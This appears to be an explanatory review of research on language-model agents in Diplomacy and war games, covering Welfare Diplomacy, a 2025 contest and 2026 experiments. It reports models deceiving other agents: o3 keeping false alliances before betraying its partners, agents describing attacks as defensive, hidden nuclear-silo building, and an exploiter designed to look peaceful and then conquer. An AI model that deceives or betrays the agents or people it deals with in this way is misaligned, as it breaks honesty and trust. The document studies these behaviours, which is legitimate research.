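The most widely told story about peace in these games comes from a public contest rather than a controlled experiment. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?*, a newsletter about the June 2025 contest, describes dozens of games that each lasted up to 36 hours. The newsletter reports that Anthropic's Claude models preferred peace even when it meant certain defeat. OpenAI's o3 maintained false alliances for dozens of turns before betraying its partners. In one game, o3 led a coalition against Germany, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, while secretly protecting Germany from elimination, and then won.

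Firstpost, a news site that summarised Every's findings, reports that in one game Claude started as an ally of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but o3 persuaded it to change sides with the prospect of a four-way draw. o3 then eliminated Claude and won. The contest's published rules list no draw, so Claude may have given up a real ally for an outcome that the game didn't offer. Firstpost also reports that o3 was by far the most successful model over 15 games.

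These observations are anecdotal. Every doesn't report how often Claude attacked or define a preference for peace. The newsletter presents highlights, which are more likely to include dramatic betrayals than quiet games. Unlike the benchmark with France, the contest also didn't keep the country and opponents constant, and DeepSeek R1's personality reportedly changed with the country it played.

Other evidence about Claude is mixed. Claude Opus 4's ratings didn't turn steeply hostile as it grew, which fits Every's description, although a friendly rating is not the same as a peaceful move. In *SPIN-Bench*, however, the older Claude 3.5 Haiku sent slightly more hostile messages than peaceful ones. None of these results shows that Claude models share a preference for peace.

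The contest does illustrate the effect of the rules. If only the winner gets anything, a player that refuses to attack can at best prevent others from winning. Such a player is also a convenient partner for one that intends to betray it later.

### Later games with models from 2026

Few results exist for newer models in standard Diplomacy. The closest comparison is Ricci's two-player war game, which tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5. The free messages in that game are not binding. Near the end, 28 percent of losing players' messages contained threats they couldn't carry out. The models also announced 41 percent of their tank production but only 14 percent of their steps towards building a nuclear silo. This looks like concealment, though Ricci notes that the models may sometimes have forgotten to mention the silo.

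The league run by Softmax is closer to the original game. Its public page listed seven competitors at round 475. Before each set of moves, every agent can send one public message and up to six private letters. It can also attach a pledge that software can check, such as keeping the peace or staying out of a province. If the agent breaks the pledge, the game records a "stab" and marks it on the map. No judge has to interpret the promises, and counting pledges and stabs over many rounds would show how long peace usually lasts.

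Such a count would still not compare different models, because Anthropic's Claude plays every seat not run by a fixed script, and competitors submit only a strategy prompt. The agents also address each other by country name, so none can recognise a partner or traitor from a previous game. Differences in the league's rankings therefore reflect how people instructed Claude to play, along with luck in which seat they got.

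## What changes when peace earns points?

In standard Diplomacy, an agent that never attacks gives up its chance of winning. Welfare Diplomacy, the variant that Mukobi and colleagues published in 2023, instead pays players for the armies they do without. It changes three rules:

- After each winter, every player receives Welfare Points equal to its supply centers minus its units.
- The game ends after a fixed number of years, even if someone reaches 18 centers.
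- Each player tries to collect as many points for itself as it can, and nobody "wins".

A player with 5 centers and 2 units therefore earns 3 points that year. It would earn 5 points with no units and none with 5 units. Players keep the points they have earned, even if they later lose all their centers.

The total number of points is fixed in the standard game, but it varies when peace earns points. If the seven powers own all 34 centers, together they earn nothing with 34 units on the board and 34 points a year if they disband them all.

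War can still gain a player points. Centers change hands only after the fall turn, so one unit can take at most one center a year. A player gives up one point to keep a unit over the winter, and a center that unit captures the next year earns one point for every year that remains. Attacking an undefended neighbor therefore breaks even with one year left and gains points with two or more, unless somebody takes the center back. Players have to find a way to disarm without inviting attack.

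### Three criteria for a test of cooperation

Mukobi and colleagues designed the variant to meet three criteria:

- **Everyone can gain from cooperating, and it is rational for each player to do so.** In technical terms, some Nash equilibria are better than others for at least one player and worse for none.
- **Playing well mostly requires cooperation among all the players.** Betrayal, and deals between some players at the expense of the rest, should matter less.
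- **The players disagree about which good outcome to choose.** This is a bargaining problem. If they can't agree, they may end up with a result that is worse for all of them.

The standard game fails on all three counts because its total score is fixed.

A simpler change would be to end the game after a fixed time and give each player the square root of its number of centers. Two players with 5 centers each would score about 4.5 together, compared with 4 if one had 9 and the other had 1, so conquest would lower the total. But players could do well by taking the unowned centers and then keeping their armies in place to defend them. Mukobi and colleagues wanted a game that also requires players to agree on how to disarm, which is harder because disarming leaves their centers open to attack.

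### Why disarmament can be rational

Mukobi and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the game with at least six players has a stable, peaceful solution. Nobody has proved this for the full game. In the simplified version, each player starts with one unit in its single home center. Each home center borders a neutral center, which nobody owns yet, and all the neutral centers border one another.

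The players follow a plan with an agreed year of disarmament, *k*:

1. On the first turn, every player moves its unit into the neutral center next to its home. It now owns two centers and has one unit.
2. Nobody moves or builds until the winter of year *k*.
3. That winter, everyone disbands, and nobody rearms.
4. If a player breaks the plan, the others take its centers, so that it ends up no better off than if it had kept to the plan.

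In a game of *T* years, each player earns one point a year before disarmament and two points a year from year *k* onwards. The total is (*k* − 1) + 2(*T* − *k* + 1) = 2*T* − *k* + 1, so each year of delay lowers it by one point. Over ten years, each player earns 20 points if everyone disarms in the first winter, 16 if they wait until year 5, and 11 if they wait until the last winter.

Late disarmament is easier to maintain, though. Until the last winter, every neutral center holds a unit that a single attacker can't push out. The only tempting way to cheat is to disband early for an extra point, but the other players can then take the empty centers.

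Disarming early earns more points, but it requires the players to coordinate a punishment for anyone who cheats. A player that keeps or rebuilds its army finds its neighbours' centers empty. To stop it, the others must rearm and work together, because a unit needs support to push out another unit. In some positions in the proof, they send two of their own units into the same province so that neither gets in and the cheat's unit can't retreat there.

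The theorem shows that the plan is a Nash equilibrium for every year *k* except *T* − 2. In a ten-year game the exception is year 8. Suppose everyone agrees to disarm that winter, but one player keeps its unit and builds a second:

| Year | Centers | Units after winter | Points earned | Points under the plan | Running gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
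| 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | +1 |
| 11, if there were one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The other players have no units in year 9 and can't build any until that winter, so they have only year 10 to fight back. In some positions, that isn't enough time to reduce the cheat below four centers. If the game had an eleventh year, they could take all its centers and cancel its gain. If the players had agreed to disarm in year 9 instead, the cheat would have only one year to make up what it lost by cheating and could at best break even. Although a known final year leads agents to attack in many small games, it does not by itself rule out disarmament here.

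The equilibrium in the proof depends on a threat of punishment that the other players might not want to carry out. They lose a point a year for every unit they build, and Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge that a player might do better by leaving the punishment to others. They also only conjecture that the full board, with its uneven borders and unequal starting positions, has similar equilibria.

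### Who gets the shared province?

Mukobi and colleagues create a bargaining problem by adding a seventh player whose home borders a neutral center that another player also wants. Only one of the two can take it. If everybody then disarms in the first winter, the player with the center earns 20 points over ten years and its rival earns 10.

Both ways of settling this are equilibria (except in a three-year game), and neither can be improved for one player without hurting another. But each player prefers the settlement that gives it the center. If both keep sending a unit there without support, neither gets in. Each then has one center and one unit, so it earns nothing and does worse than if it had let the other player take the center.

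On the full map, this kind of dispute is most likely in the Balkans, where Austria, Italy, Russia and Turkey can each reach some of the unowned centers in Serbia, Rumania, Bulgaria and Greece.

### Nash welfare: a score that penalises inequality

Mukobi and colleagues use Nash welfare, the product of all players' scores, because a sum would show how much the players earned together but not whether one of them took nearly all of it. They divide each player's points by the number of years and report the seventh root of the product, so the result is on the scale of points per player per year.

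Here is the calculation for two invented games with three players, which uses a cube root instead:

| Scores | Sum | Product | Cube root of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 27 | 3.0 |
| 7, 1, 1 | 9 | 7 | about 1.9 |

The sum is the same, but the second game scores much lower because two players did badly. If one player earns nothing, the Nash welfare is zero, however well the others do.

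To find the best possible score on the real map, Mukobi and colleagues wrote a fixed strategy that divides up the unowned centers peacefully in the first year and then disbands every unit. Six powers get five centers each and Italy gets four, because 34 centers don't divide evenly among seven powers. The resulting score is the seventh root of 5⁶ × 4, or about 4.8.

A fairly high Nash welfare can come from passive players who never negotiate, as well as from skilled diplomacy. If none of the seven powers ever moved and all of them disbanded their units in the first winter, Russia would earn four points a year and the others three, for a Nash welfare of about 3.1.

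### What the 2023 models did

Mukobi and colleagues tested each model in self-play, in which copies of one model hold every seat. Each game lasted ten in-game years, with three rounds of messages per turn. They ran only five games per condition because most games used more than three million tokens (pieces of words) of prompts, which made running more too expensive.

GPT-4 had the highest Nash welfare. Anthropic's Claude 2.0 also did better than a player choosing its moves at random, but many models did no better than random, and Claude Instant 1.2 came last. The random player does better than one might expect, probably because it sometimes disbands units by chance, which earns points.

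These results are dated, since the models are all from 2023, but they do show that a model can follow the game's format without playing well. Mukobi and colleagues also measured basic proficiency, the average of three rates: replies the software could read, orders that were legal, and centers on the map that somebody owned. Most models scored high on this, including some with poor Nash welfare. Llama 2, for example, took no extra centers and then seemed to alternate between disbanding many units and rebuilding them.

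GPT-4's games were strikingly calm. In the five that Mukobi and colleagues examined closely, its agents took unowned centers and soon began to disband their units. Some kept units for a while for defence, but all eventually started disbanding, and none rearmed. The agents very rarely tried to enter a province that another power occupied, and they didn't form alliances against anyone.

The agents hardly bargained either. In one game, Austria announced it would move towards Serbia and Bulgaria. When Turkey replied that it wanted Bulgaria too, Austria gave way at once. This kept the peace, but it means the games barely tested the third criterion, the ability to settle a real conflict of interest.

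Even so, Nash welfare was significantly lower when the agents couldn't write to each other, and it tended to rise with the number of message rounds. Basic proficiency stayed about the same, so the agents without messages weren't just making more illegal moves.

Mukobi and colleagues also changed 11 parts of the prompt one at a time, mostly with Claude Instant. One change renamed the points "Oppression Points" and described them as an investment in controlling citizens, which tests whether the word "welfare" makes agents peaceful. Some of the 11 changes raised Claude Instant's Nash welfare, but never to the level of random play. They suspect welfare rose because the shorter prompts confused the model less. When they tried some of the changes on GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, welfare stayed the same or fell.

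### Is there less fighting than in standard Diplomacy?

To compare the two versions, Mukobi and colleagues counted "stolen" centers, those one player captured from another. They plotted the average for games of different lengths, and it was much higher in standard Diplomacy. GPT-4's basic proficiency was about the same in both versions, so the difference doesn't seem to come from agents understanding one set of rules better.

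GPT-4 also reasoned differently in the standard game. Its agents planned attacks on third parties and supported each other's units into occupied provinces. England decided to "play along with Germany for now" while preparing a possible surprise attack. When Germany moved to capture Brest, a French home center, it told France that this was "a defensive move, not an offensive one." In the games Mukobi and colleagues read, the agents always described their aggressive moves as defensive. Still, the agents fought very little by the standards of human Diplomacy games.

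The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring, because the prompts differed too. The welfare version's prompt explained the new rules, but it also gave strategic advice that the standard prompt didn't. It told agents that they would need some military power to enforce agreements and defend themselves, but that with "strong peaceful alliances" they might do well to disband some units. To separate the two effects, a researcher could run the welfare version with the rules alone, or give agents in the standard game similar advice about alliances.

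Even with matching prompts, a count of stolen centers would need careful interpretation. Agents that have disbanded their units can't capture anything, whether or not they would otherwise attack. The count also includes centers that a player gives up willingly in a trade, although Mukobi and colleagues saw no sign of this in practice. The comparison does show that the welfare version as a whole, including its prompt, produced much less conquest.

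### How the exploiter works

Researchers measure exploitability to find out whether anyone could have profited from attacking in a peaceful game. Exploitability is how much a player can gain by attacking others who keep to their strategy. It is zero for a lone attacker in a Nash equilibrium.

Calculating this exactly would require finding the best possible attack in a very large game, so Mukobi and colleagues built an exploiter and measured how much it gained. They first tried just telling language models to exploit the other players, but this worked much less well than their final design, which combines GPT-4 with a separate Diplomacy program. That program had learned to play standard Diplomacy without messages through reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward).

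The exploiter goes through three stages:

1. It plays as the ordinary GPT-4 agent, so it looks peaceful.
2. When the other players have ten or fewer units between them, or after three years if that comes sooner, the Diplomacy program takes over and starts to conquer.
3. When an exploiter has more than ten centers, or two years are left, GPT-4 takes over again. It disbands the army and collects points on everything the program captured.

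An invented ten-year game shows why this pays. The exploiter starts with the same five centers as a peaceful player, and nobody fights back.

| Year | Centers | Units after winter | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 to 10 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The exploiter finishes with 86 points, while a player that stayed peaceful with five centers would have 50. The exploiter lost six points by going to war in years 3 and 4, then earned seven extra points a year for six years. The strategy works only if its victims stay passive to the end, because from year 5 the exploiter has no army either.

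Mukobi and colleagues had a single exploiter play England, France, Germany, Italy and Turkey in separate games. For each country, they compared the exploiter's points with that country's average in the five peaceful games, and they reported the largest of the five gains. They also tried five pairs of exploiters. For each pair, they counted the smaller of the two gains, so a pair scores well only if both members benefit from the attack.

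A single exploiter could profit at the other players' expense. Pairs of exploiters conquered more of the map but had a lower exploitability score, because they had to share what they took. The paired exploiters weren't designed to coordinate, and Mukobi and colleagues chose countries for them that don't border each other so that they wouldn't interfere with each other.

The size of the gain is uncertain. Each exploiter or pair played only one game, and the largest of five single results tends to be a lucky one. But a better-designed exploiter might gain more, so a low score on this test would not prove that a group of agents is safe. The evidence that someone could profit is stronger than the evidence for any particular amount, especially since the game records show that the victims did very little to prevent it.

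### Why the victims didn't resist

Mukobi and colleagues examined two games in which the exploiters did especially well against GPT-4. In the first, the exploiter was Germany, which by spring 1905 had captured an English home center and built three new units. England, which had no units left, wrote in its private reasoning that it was heartening to see Germany and the others upholding their non-aggression pacts. France, whose only unit was in Marseilles, told Germany, "I'm glad to see our peaceful coexistence continues," and announced to everyone that the unit would stay where it was.

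That winter, Austria wrote that Germany's aggression was worrying but that Germany didn't seem to be a direct threat. It then disbanded its only unit to earn another point.

In the second game, France and Russia were the exploiters. Germany saw that French units were on its border and that Munich was empty. It reasoned that its alliances would provide enough support if anyone attacked, and it left its units where they were. It lost Munich and made no defensive plans with its allies afterwards. Russia drove an Austrian unit out of Budapest. Austria replied that the move was unexpected but that they could still coexist peacefully, then disbanded its fleet in Trieste. In winter 1906, Russia captured the last of Turkey's centers. In its private reasoning, Turkey still listed Russia among its peaceful allies and described disbanding every unit as a success.

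Some of these agents failed to recognise an attack, or recognised it and disarmed anyway. Others left centers open that they could have defended. None organised a joint response, which is what maintains peace in the simplified game. The prompt doesn't fully explain these mistakes, since it included a statement that agents would need some military power and an instruction not to "romanticize things".

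In self-play, the GPT-4 agents reached the kind of early peace that people who knew Diplomacy had not expected, and most or all of their units were gone well before the end. Before anyone had played the variant, Mukobi and colleagues asked for comments in online Diplomacy communities. Respondents thought it extremely unlikely that all seven players would agree on peace early and never deviate, or that disbanding every unit would work, and they expected betrayals near the end.

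GPT-4's peaceful games look much like the equilibrium in the simplified game. In both, players take the neutral centers, disband and stay at home. They differ in how players would respond to an attacker, but no attacker appears in self-play. Agents that would punish aggression can therefore leave the same records and get the same Nash welfare as agents that would congratulate the aggressor. GPT-4's peace lasted to the end of the game, but it was not durable in the sense used here because players had a good reason to break it.

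A less secure group can even score higher on Nash welfare. If each power in the best possible peaceful game kept one unit for protection, the score would fall from about 4.8 to about 3.8. One unit each might not stop an exploiter, but the example shows why Mukobi and colleagues report exploitability alongside welfare. Self-play also doesn't show how an agent would behave with unfamiliar partners, who may be less willing to disarm.

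### Later games with newer models

Researchers have used the game since 2023, but mostly to study other things. *DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) takes its version of Diplomacy from Mukobi and colleagues and makes it one of six games, including StarCraft II, in a general test of decision-making. The Diplomacy results count toward scores for strategic planning, social reasoning and team collaboration. A high score on the test suggests general ability, but it is little evidence of whether a model keeps the peace.

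The most informative later experiment comes from a paper on translation, *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026). Seven copies of Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) played Welfare Diplomacy for four game years, with five rounds of messages per phase and five games per setup. Nash welfare was higher when the agents could exchange meaningful messages than when they exchanged none or only random ones. This matches the 2023 finding on messages, and the comparison with random messages shows that the content helped, not just having something to read.

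In other games, Mohammed and colleagues split the powers into two language groups. England, Italy, Russia and Turkey wrote in English, while Austria, France and Germany wrote in German, French or Arabic, and a translation model carried messages between the groups. Welfare stayed fairly stable, but the numbers of failed orders and contested provinces varied more.

The translation models rendered "disarmament" as "armament" 46 times in 75 games. Games with more of these errors tended to have more contested provinces (a correlation of 0.34) and more failed orders (0.32), but the errors had almost no correlation with Nash welfare. They could plausibly have caused conflict by turning a promise to disarm into a threat, but the correlations don't prove that they did. The errors may have been more common with particular translation models or languages that also caused other misunderstandings.

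This experiment can't show whether newer agents defend their peace any better than GPT-4 did, because none of its four measures of play (average welfare, Nash welfare, failed orders and contested provinces) tracks what an attacker could gain. The 2023 exploiter would also need a new schedule. It can wait up to three years before attacking and starts to disarm when two years are left, so it would have little or no time for conquest in a four-year game.

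Newer models may not disarm as readily as GPT-4 did in 2023. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas that they play only once, with or without reasoning enabled. This doesn't predict how they would play a ten-year game, because a single round gives no opportunity for retaliation. Repeating the exploiter experiment with current models, and with several games per exploiter, would test whether they still disarm and whether they have learned to defend themselves.

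## Why do agents attack when mutual restraint is better for all than war?

In Chupilkin's game, two agents that hold back do better than two that attack each other, yet pairs that didn't know the game's length went to war in 52 of 80 games. In theory, agents might attack because each may fear that the other will strike first and neither can bind itself to a promise. If agents know which round is last, that can also undo cooperation in all earlier rounds.

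### Promises that nobody can enforce

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so both usually prefer some settlement to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. First, each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. Second, the two sides may face a commitment problem: both prefer some deal to war, but at least one would gain by breaking it, and no outside authority can enforce it.

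Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Chupilkin's agents rank the outcomes in the same order as the gunslingers.

The same problem can arise between states. Suppose two states dispute land worth 100 points, and each loses 10 points if they go to war. If whoever strikes first wins 55 percent of the time, a surprise attack yields an average of 55 − 10 = 45 points, so both prefer an equal split. If the first to strike wins 70 percent of the time, a surprise attack yields an average of 60. Each state then needs at least 60 points to prefer peace, but there are only 100 to share. An equal split would still be better for both than starting a war at the same time, which would give each an average of 50 −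 10 = 40 points, but neither can trust the other to keep to the split.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large. He argues that even in July 1914, European leaders didn't think every possible deal would leave one side wanting to attack. He expects smaller advantages to make war more likely by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep.

A commitment problem can also arise when power shifts. A state that is about to grow stronger can't promise not to use its strength later, so its rival may attack before the balance changes. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) traces both such preventive wars and first strikes to large, rapid shifts in power. Ricci's war game has such a shift, because a ceasefire gives the opponent three turns to finish a nuclear bomb. In Chupilkin's game, nobody grows stronger between rounds, so it tests only the first-strike problem.

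### When restraint pays

Fearon argues that playing repeatedly can't help the gunslingers, because a dead victim can't retaliate. Nobody can retaliate in Chupilkin's game either, since the first attack ends it. But the attacker also gives up whatever it would have gained in later rounds, and this can be enough to deter an attack.

Take the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma table: *T* = 5 for attacking a peaceful partner, *R* = 3 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual attack and 0 for the victim of a one-sided attack. Suppose that points add up over the rounds, that nobody earns anything after an attack, and that each peaceful round leads to another with probability *p*. If both agents always hold back, each can expect

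3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + … = 3/(1 − *p*)

An attack earns 5 points once, while continued restraint earns an average of 3/(1 − *p*) points. Restraint therefore earns at least as much if *p* is at least 1 − *R*/*T* = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. At *p* = 0.4, a peaceful game lasts only about 1.7 rounds on average, so restraint can be worthwhile even when the game is likely to end soon.

The threshold was one half in the earlier example, where both sides kept fighting and each earned 1 point a round. More generally, if each later round is worth *w* points to the attacker, *p* must be at least 2/(5 − *w*).

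| After a successful attack | Points per later round (*w*) | Lowest *p* at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|
| The game ends | 0 | 0.40 |
| Both sides keep fighting | 1 | 0.50 |
| The attacker keeps some of its gains | 2 | 0.67 |
| The attacker lives at least as well as in peace | 3 or more | None |

The gunslingers are in the last row. Whoever survives a surprise attack loses nothing by ending the relationship, so the prospect of future interaction can't keep the peace, however long the players expect it to last.

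These thresholds assume that the agent is sure how its partner will act. Suppose instead that it sees a probability *q* of an attack in round 1, but expects peace to last if neither side attacks in that round. Holding back is then worth (1 − *q*) × 3/(1 − *p*), and attacking is worth 5(1 − *q*) + *q*. If *p* is 0.5, the agent should attack when *q* is above one half. If *p* is 0.9, it should attack only when *q* is above about 96 percent. So fear of an attack can justify a first strike by an agent that would prefer peace, but only if the fear is strong or the game is likely to end soon.

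### How a known last round undoes the earlier ones

Backward induction means working out what players will do in the last round, then in the round before it, and so on back to the start. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) contains a short proof by this method that self-interested players never help each other in a game where they must give up points to do so. In the last round, helping only loses the player points, so a self-interested player refuses. In the round before, nothing a player does can change the refusals to come, so helping again only loses the player points. The same argument applies to every earlier round.

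This argument doesn't carry over directly to Chupilkin's game, where an attack affects later rounds by ending the game. With the payoffs above and ten rounds, both agents attack in round 10 and score 1 each. In round 9, holding back earns 3 points now and 1 in round 10, a total of 4, while a surprise attack earns 5. Both therefore attack in round 9 and, for the same reason, in every earlier round.

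This result depends on how many points each outcome is worth. If the same four outcomes were worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, holding back in round 9 would earn 3 + 2 = 5 points, while a surprise attack would earn only 4. Two agents could then rationally keep the peace for nine rounds and attack only in the tenth. Chupilkin only ranks the outcomes for the agents, so an agent that adds up its points can't conclude from the rules alone that it should attack at once.

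### Chupilkin's four conditions

Chupilkin's May 2026 experiment tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Sonnet. Each model played 20 games in each of four conditions, for 320 games in all. In the baseline, two agents played without knowing how many rounds there would be. The other conditions each changed one thing: a third agent joined, the agents learned that there were exactly ten rounds, or they could send public messages. The limit was ten rounds in every condition, so telling the agents about it changed only what they knew.

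The table shows the share of games with a war. The figures for single models combine each model's published average with its published changes between conditions.

| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

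A third agent and a known end to the game each raised the war rate for every model. Messages lowered it for every model except Sonnet, which had no wars to prevent. The effects varied a lot in size. A known end took Sonnet from no wars to war in every game, but it added one war in 20 games for GPT-5, whose war rate was already too close to 100 percent to rise much.

Messages mainly reduced the number of wars in which both agents attacked, from 27 to 7. The number of one-sided wars hardly changed (25 in the baseline, 27 with messages). In about a third of games with messages, one agent still attacked a partner that was holding back.

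GPT-5's messages illustrate the commitment problem. In some games its agents proposed a rule that anyone who planned to attack should first announce "ATTACK NEXT ROUND". If both sides obeyed, an attacker would get 1 point for a mutual attack instead of 5 for a surprise attack, so neither side would have a reason to start. But nothing enforced the rule, so agents still had an incentive to attack without warning. GPT-5's agents proposed rules like this in about 29 percent of their messages and openly argued for attacking in 49 percent. They still went to war in 18 of their 20 games.

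Among the other models, GPT-5 Mini often promised to do nothing and asked its partner to do the same, Gemini stressed what both would gain from continued peace, and Sonnet described a partnership. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini had far fewer wars with messages than without, but the experiment doesn't show whether message style mattered, because each model wrote in its own style to copies of itself.

### When the wars began

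Most wars began before the agents knew anything about each other. The last column below, calculated from Chupilkin's counts, is the capped average described earlier, which counts a game without war as ten peaceful rounds.

| Condition | Wars | Began in round 1 | Began later | Peaceful rounds, all 80 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52 | 51 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Three agents | 65 | 59 | 6 | 2.3 |
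| Known end | 80 | 60 | 20 | 1.7 |
| Public messages | 34 | 33 | 1 | 5.8 |

In the games with messages, for example, 46 peaceful games contribute 460 rounds and the one delayed war adds one more, which gives 461/80, or about 5.8.

Almost all baseline wars began in round 1, so broken promises and revenge can't explain them. The agents either feared being attacked, wanted to gain from a surprise attack, or had concluded from the rules that attacking was correct.

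In the games with a known end, 60 of the 80 wars began in round 1, as full backward induction predicts for the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs. Of the other 20, one began in round 2, 18 in rounds 3 to 9 and one in round 10. Chupilkin's average of 1.7 peaceful rounds implies that the middle 18 began around round 8 on average, so those agents generally kept the peace until shortly before the end.

Most of the delayed wars may be Sonnet's. Sonnet had 20 wars in games with a known end and six in games with three agents, and these conditions had the same numbers of delayed wars. In each of the other two conditions, Sonnet had no wars and only one war was delayed. These counts would fit if Sonnet started peacefully and attacked later while the other models usually attacked at once, but matching totals don't prove that the delayed wars were Sonnet's.

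### Do three agents behave differently from two?

A third agent adds another chance that somebody attacks, so the war rate should rise even if no agent changes its behavior. In GPT-5 Mini's baseline, both agents held back in 25 percent of games, as expected if each independently held back half the time (0.5 × 0.5). Three such agents would all hold back in 12.5 percent of games, so the war rate would rise from 75 to 87.5 percent.

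The same calculation for all four models gives an average war rate of about 71 percent with three agents, compared with the actual 81.3 percent. So roughly 6 of the 16 extra percentage points come from having a third agent that might attack, and the other 10 seem to come from agents behaving differently. The calculation assumes that agents decide independently. This seems reasonable for the baseline, because the calculation predicts about 26 one-sided and 26 two-sided wars there, close to the 25 and 27 that Chupilkin counted.

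In the last round of the baseline games, 79 of 160 agents (49 percent) attacked. In games with three agents, 149 of 240 (62 percent) did. Most wars began immediately, so these figures are close to the share of agents that attacked on their first move.

Most of the change in behavior comes from Sonnet. It never attacked in the baseline, so the calculation predicts no wars with three agents, but there were six wars in 20 games. If the true war rates were equal, a difference this large would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time. For the other three models, the predicted war rate averages 94 percent and the actual rate averages 98 percent, a difference too small to show much.

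An agent has good reason to be more cautious with two partners than with one. If each independently has a 20 percent chance of attacking, the chance that at least one attacks is 36 percent. An agent that tolerates a 20 percent risk might strike first at 36 percent, even if it trusts each partner as much as it would trust a single one.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) also finds less cooperation in larger groups, but there selfishness spreads because it scores higher than cooperation, even without fear of attack. The paper uses strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three social dilemmas and simulates cultural evolution, in which successful strategies spread. Larger groups ended up with mostly selfish strategies and low welfare in all three games. In groups of four, cooperation partly survived in two of the three.

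### Does a known end always lead to war?

Other experiments with a known end found much more cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in repeated games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated their length. Defecting didn't end the game, so the other player could respond.

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
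|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 99–100% | 56–57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 3% | Below 3% |

People typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round of such games, according to Affonso.

Part of the gap between these results and Chupilkin's comes from the measure, which counts a whole game as a war if either agent attacks even once. If two agents each cooperated 57 percent of the time in round 10 and decided independently, both would cooperate in only about 32 percent of games. The last round alone would produce a war rate of 68 percent, even after nine peaceful rounds. Two copies of Gemini 3 Pro that always defected in round 10 would have a war rate of 100 percent.

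Gemini 3 Pro shows the clearest last-round effect. It cooperated more than 54 percent of the time through round 9 and never in round 10. Nobody could punish it for defecting in round 10, and it seems to have taken this into account only in that round, since full backward induction would have led it to defect from the start.

The decline for Claude Opus is harder to interpret. The most advanced models in Affonso's paper played against fixed strategies, some of which always defect, with one run per pairing. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 5 percent of the time after a defection. Its lower cooperation in round 10 may therefore reflect how many opponents had already defected. Measuring the effect of the last round itself would require looking only at opponents that had cooperated until then.

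The end of a game often has little effect on how smaller models play. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested models that run on local computers. The smaller ones made the same choices whatever information the prompt gave about the game's length. The larger one reacted to a stated end, but didn't reason backward from it round by round.

In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of instructions about the future in models with up to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model the same record of past play, then told it either that the current round was the last, or that there was a 99 percent chance of another round and it should maximise its long-run points. In a game about a shared resource, the second instruction raised restraint from 44 to 59 percent. In a game about contributing to a common fund, cooperation was about 73 percent under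 both instructions, although a player in the last round always earns more by keeping its contribution.

A shorter expected future doesn't always reduce cooperation. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), an OpenAI model cooperated in every round of a tournament in which each match had a 75 percent chance of ending after any round. With the payoffs used here, the threat of retaliation makes restraint worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least 50 percent, and in that tournament it was 25 percent.

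Chupilkin's 100 percent war rate comes from a game in which one attack is final and each agent makes up to ten decisions, any of which can start a war. It is therefore not a general result about how language models behave when they know when a game will end.

### What the agents gave as reasons

In its private explanations from the baseline, GPT-5 often wrote that attacking avoids the worst outcome. This follows the maximin rule of choosing the action whose worst result is least bad. The worst result of attacking is mutual war, while an agent that holds back may suffer a one-sided attack. Sonnet wrote that it chose to do nothing "to signal cooperation", and later that attacking would give up a series of good outcomes for a single better one.

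When the game had a known end, Gemini and GPT-5 used backward induction, reasoning from the last round back to the first. Chupilkin sorted all the explanations by searching for typical phrases. Backward induction made up 27.3 percent of explanations in games with a known end, compared with 1.2 percent in the baseline. With three agents, fear and precaution rose from 27.9 to 34.4 percent.

The first of these changes is too large to be explained by how entries are counted, but the second may not be. Each agent writes one explanation per round, so a peaceful game produces ten times as many entries as one that ends in war in round 1. The baseline has 666 entries, and 400 of them come from Sonnet, which supplied only a quarter of the games. Games that ended in war account for about 16 percent of entries in the baseline and 39 percent with three agents. Fearful entries could therefore have become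 more common because there were more wars. Counting only each agent's first explanation would remove most of this problem.

It is also unclear whether the explanations influenced the choices. The prompt lists the reply's fields in the order action, message, reasoning. A model that follows this order writes "attack" before it writes why, so its explanation may be a justification after the fact. Some models also reason internally before they reply, and the private explanation doesn't record that reasoning. Chupilkin warns against treating the explanations as direct evidence of a model's thinking, and regards them as a record of the considerations the model presented as relevant.

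Changing the payoffs is a better way to separate fear from temptation. In a stag hunt, nobody gains by attacking a peaceful partner, but an agent that expects an attack should still attack first, so only fear can cause a war. Fearon thinks two states could easily solve this problem by talking.

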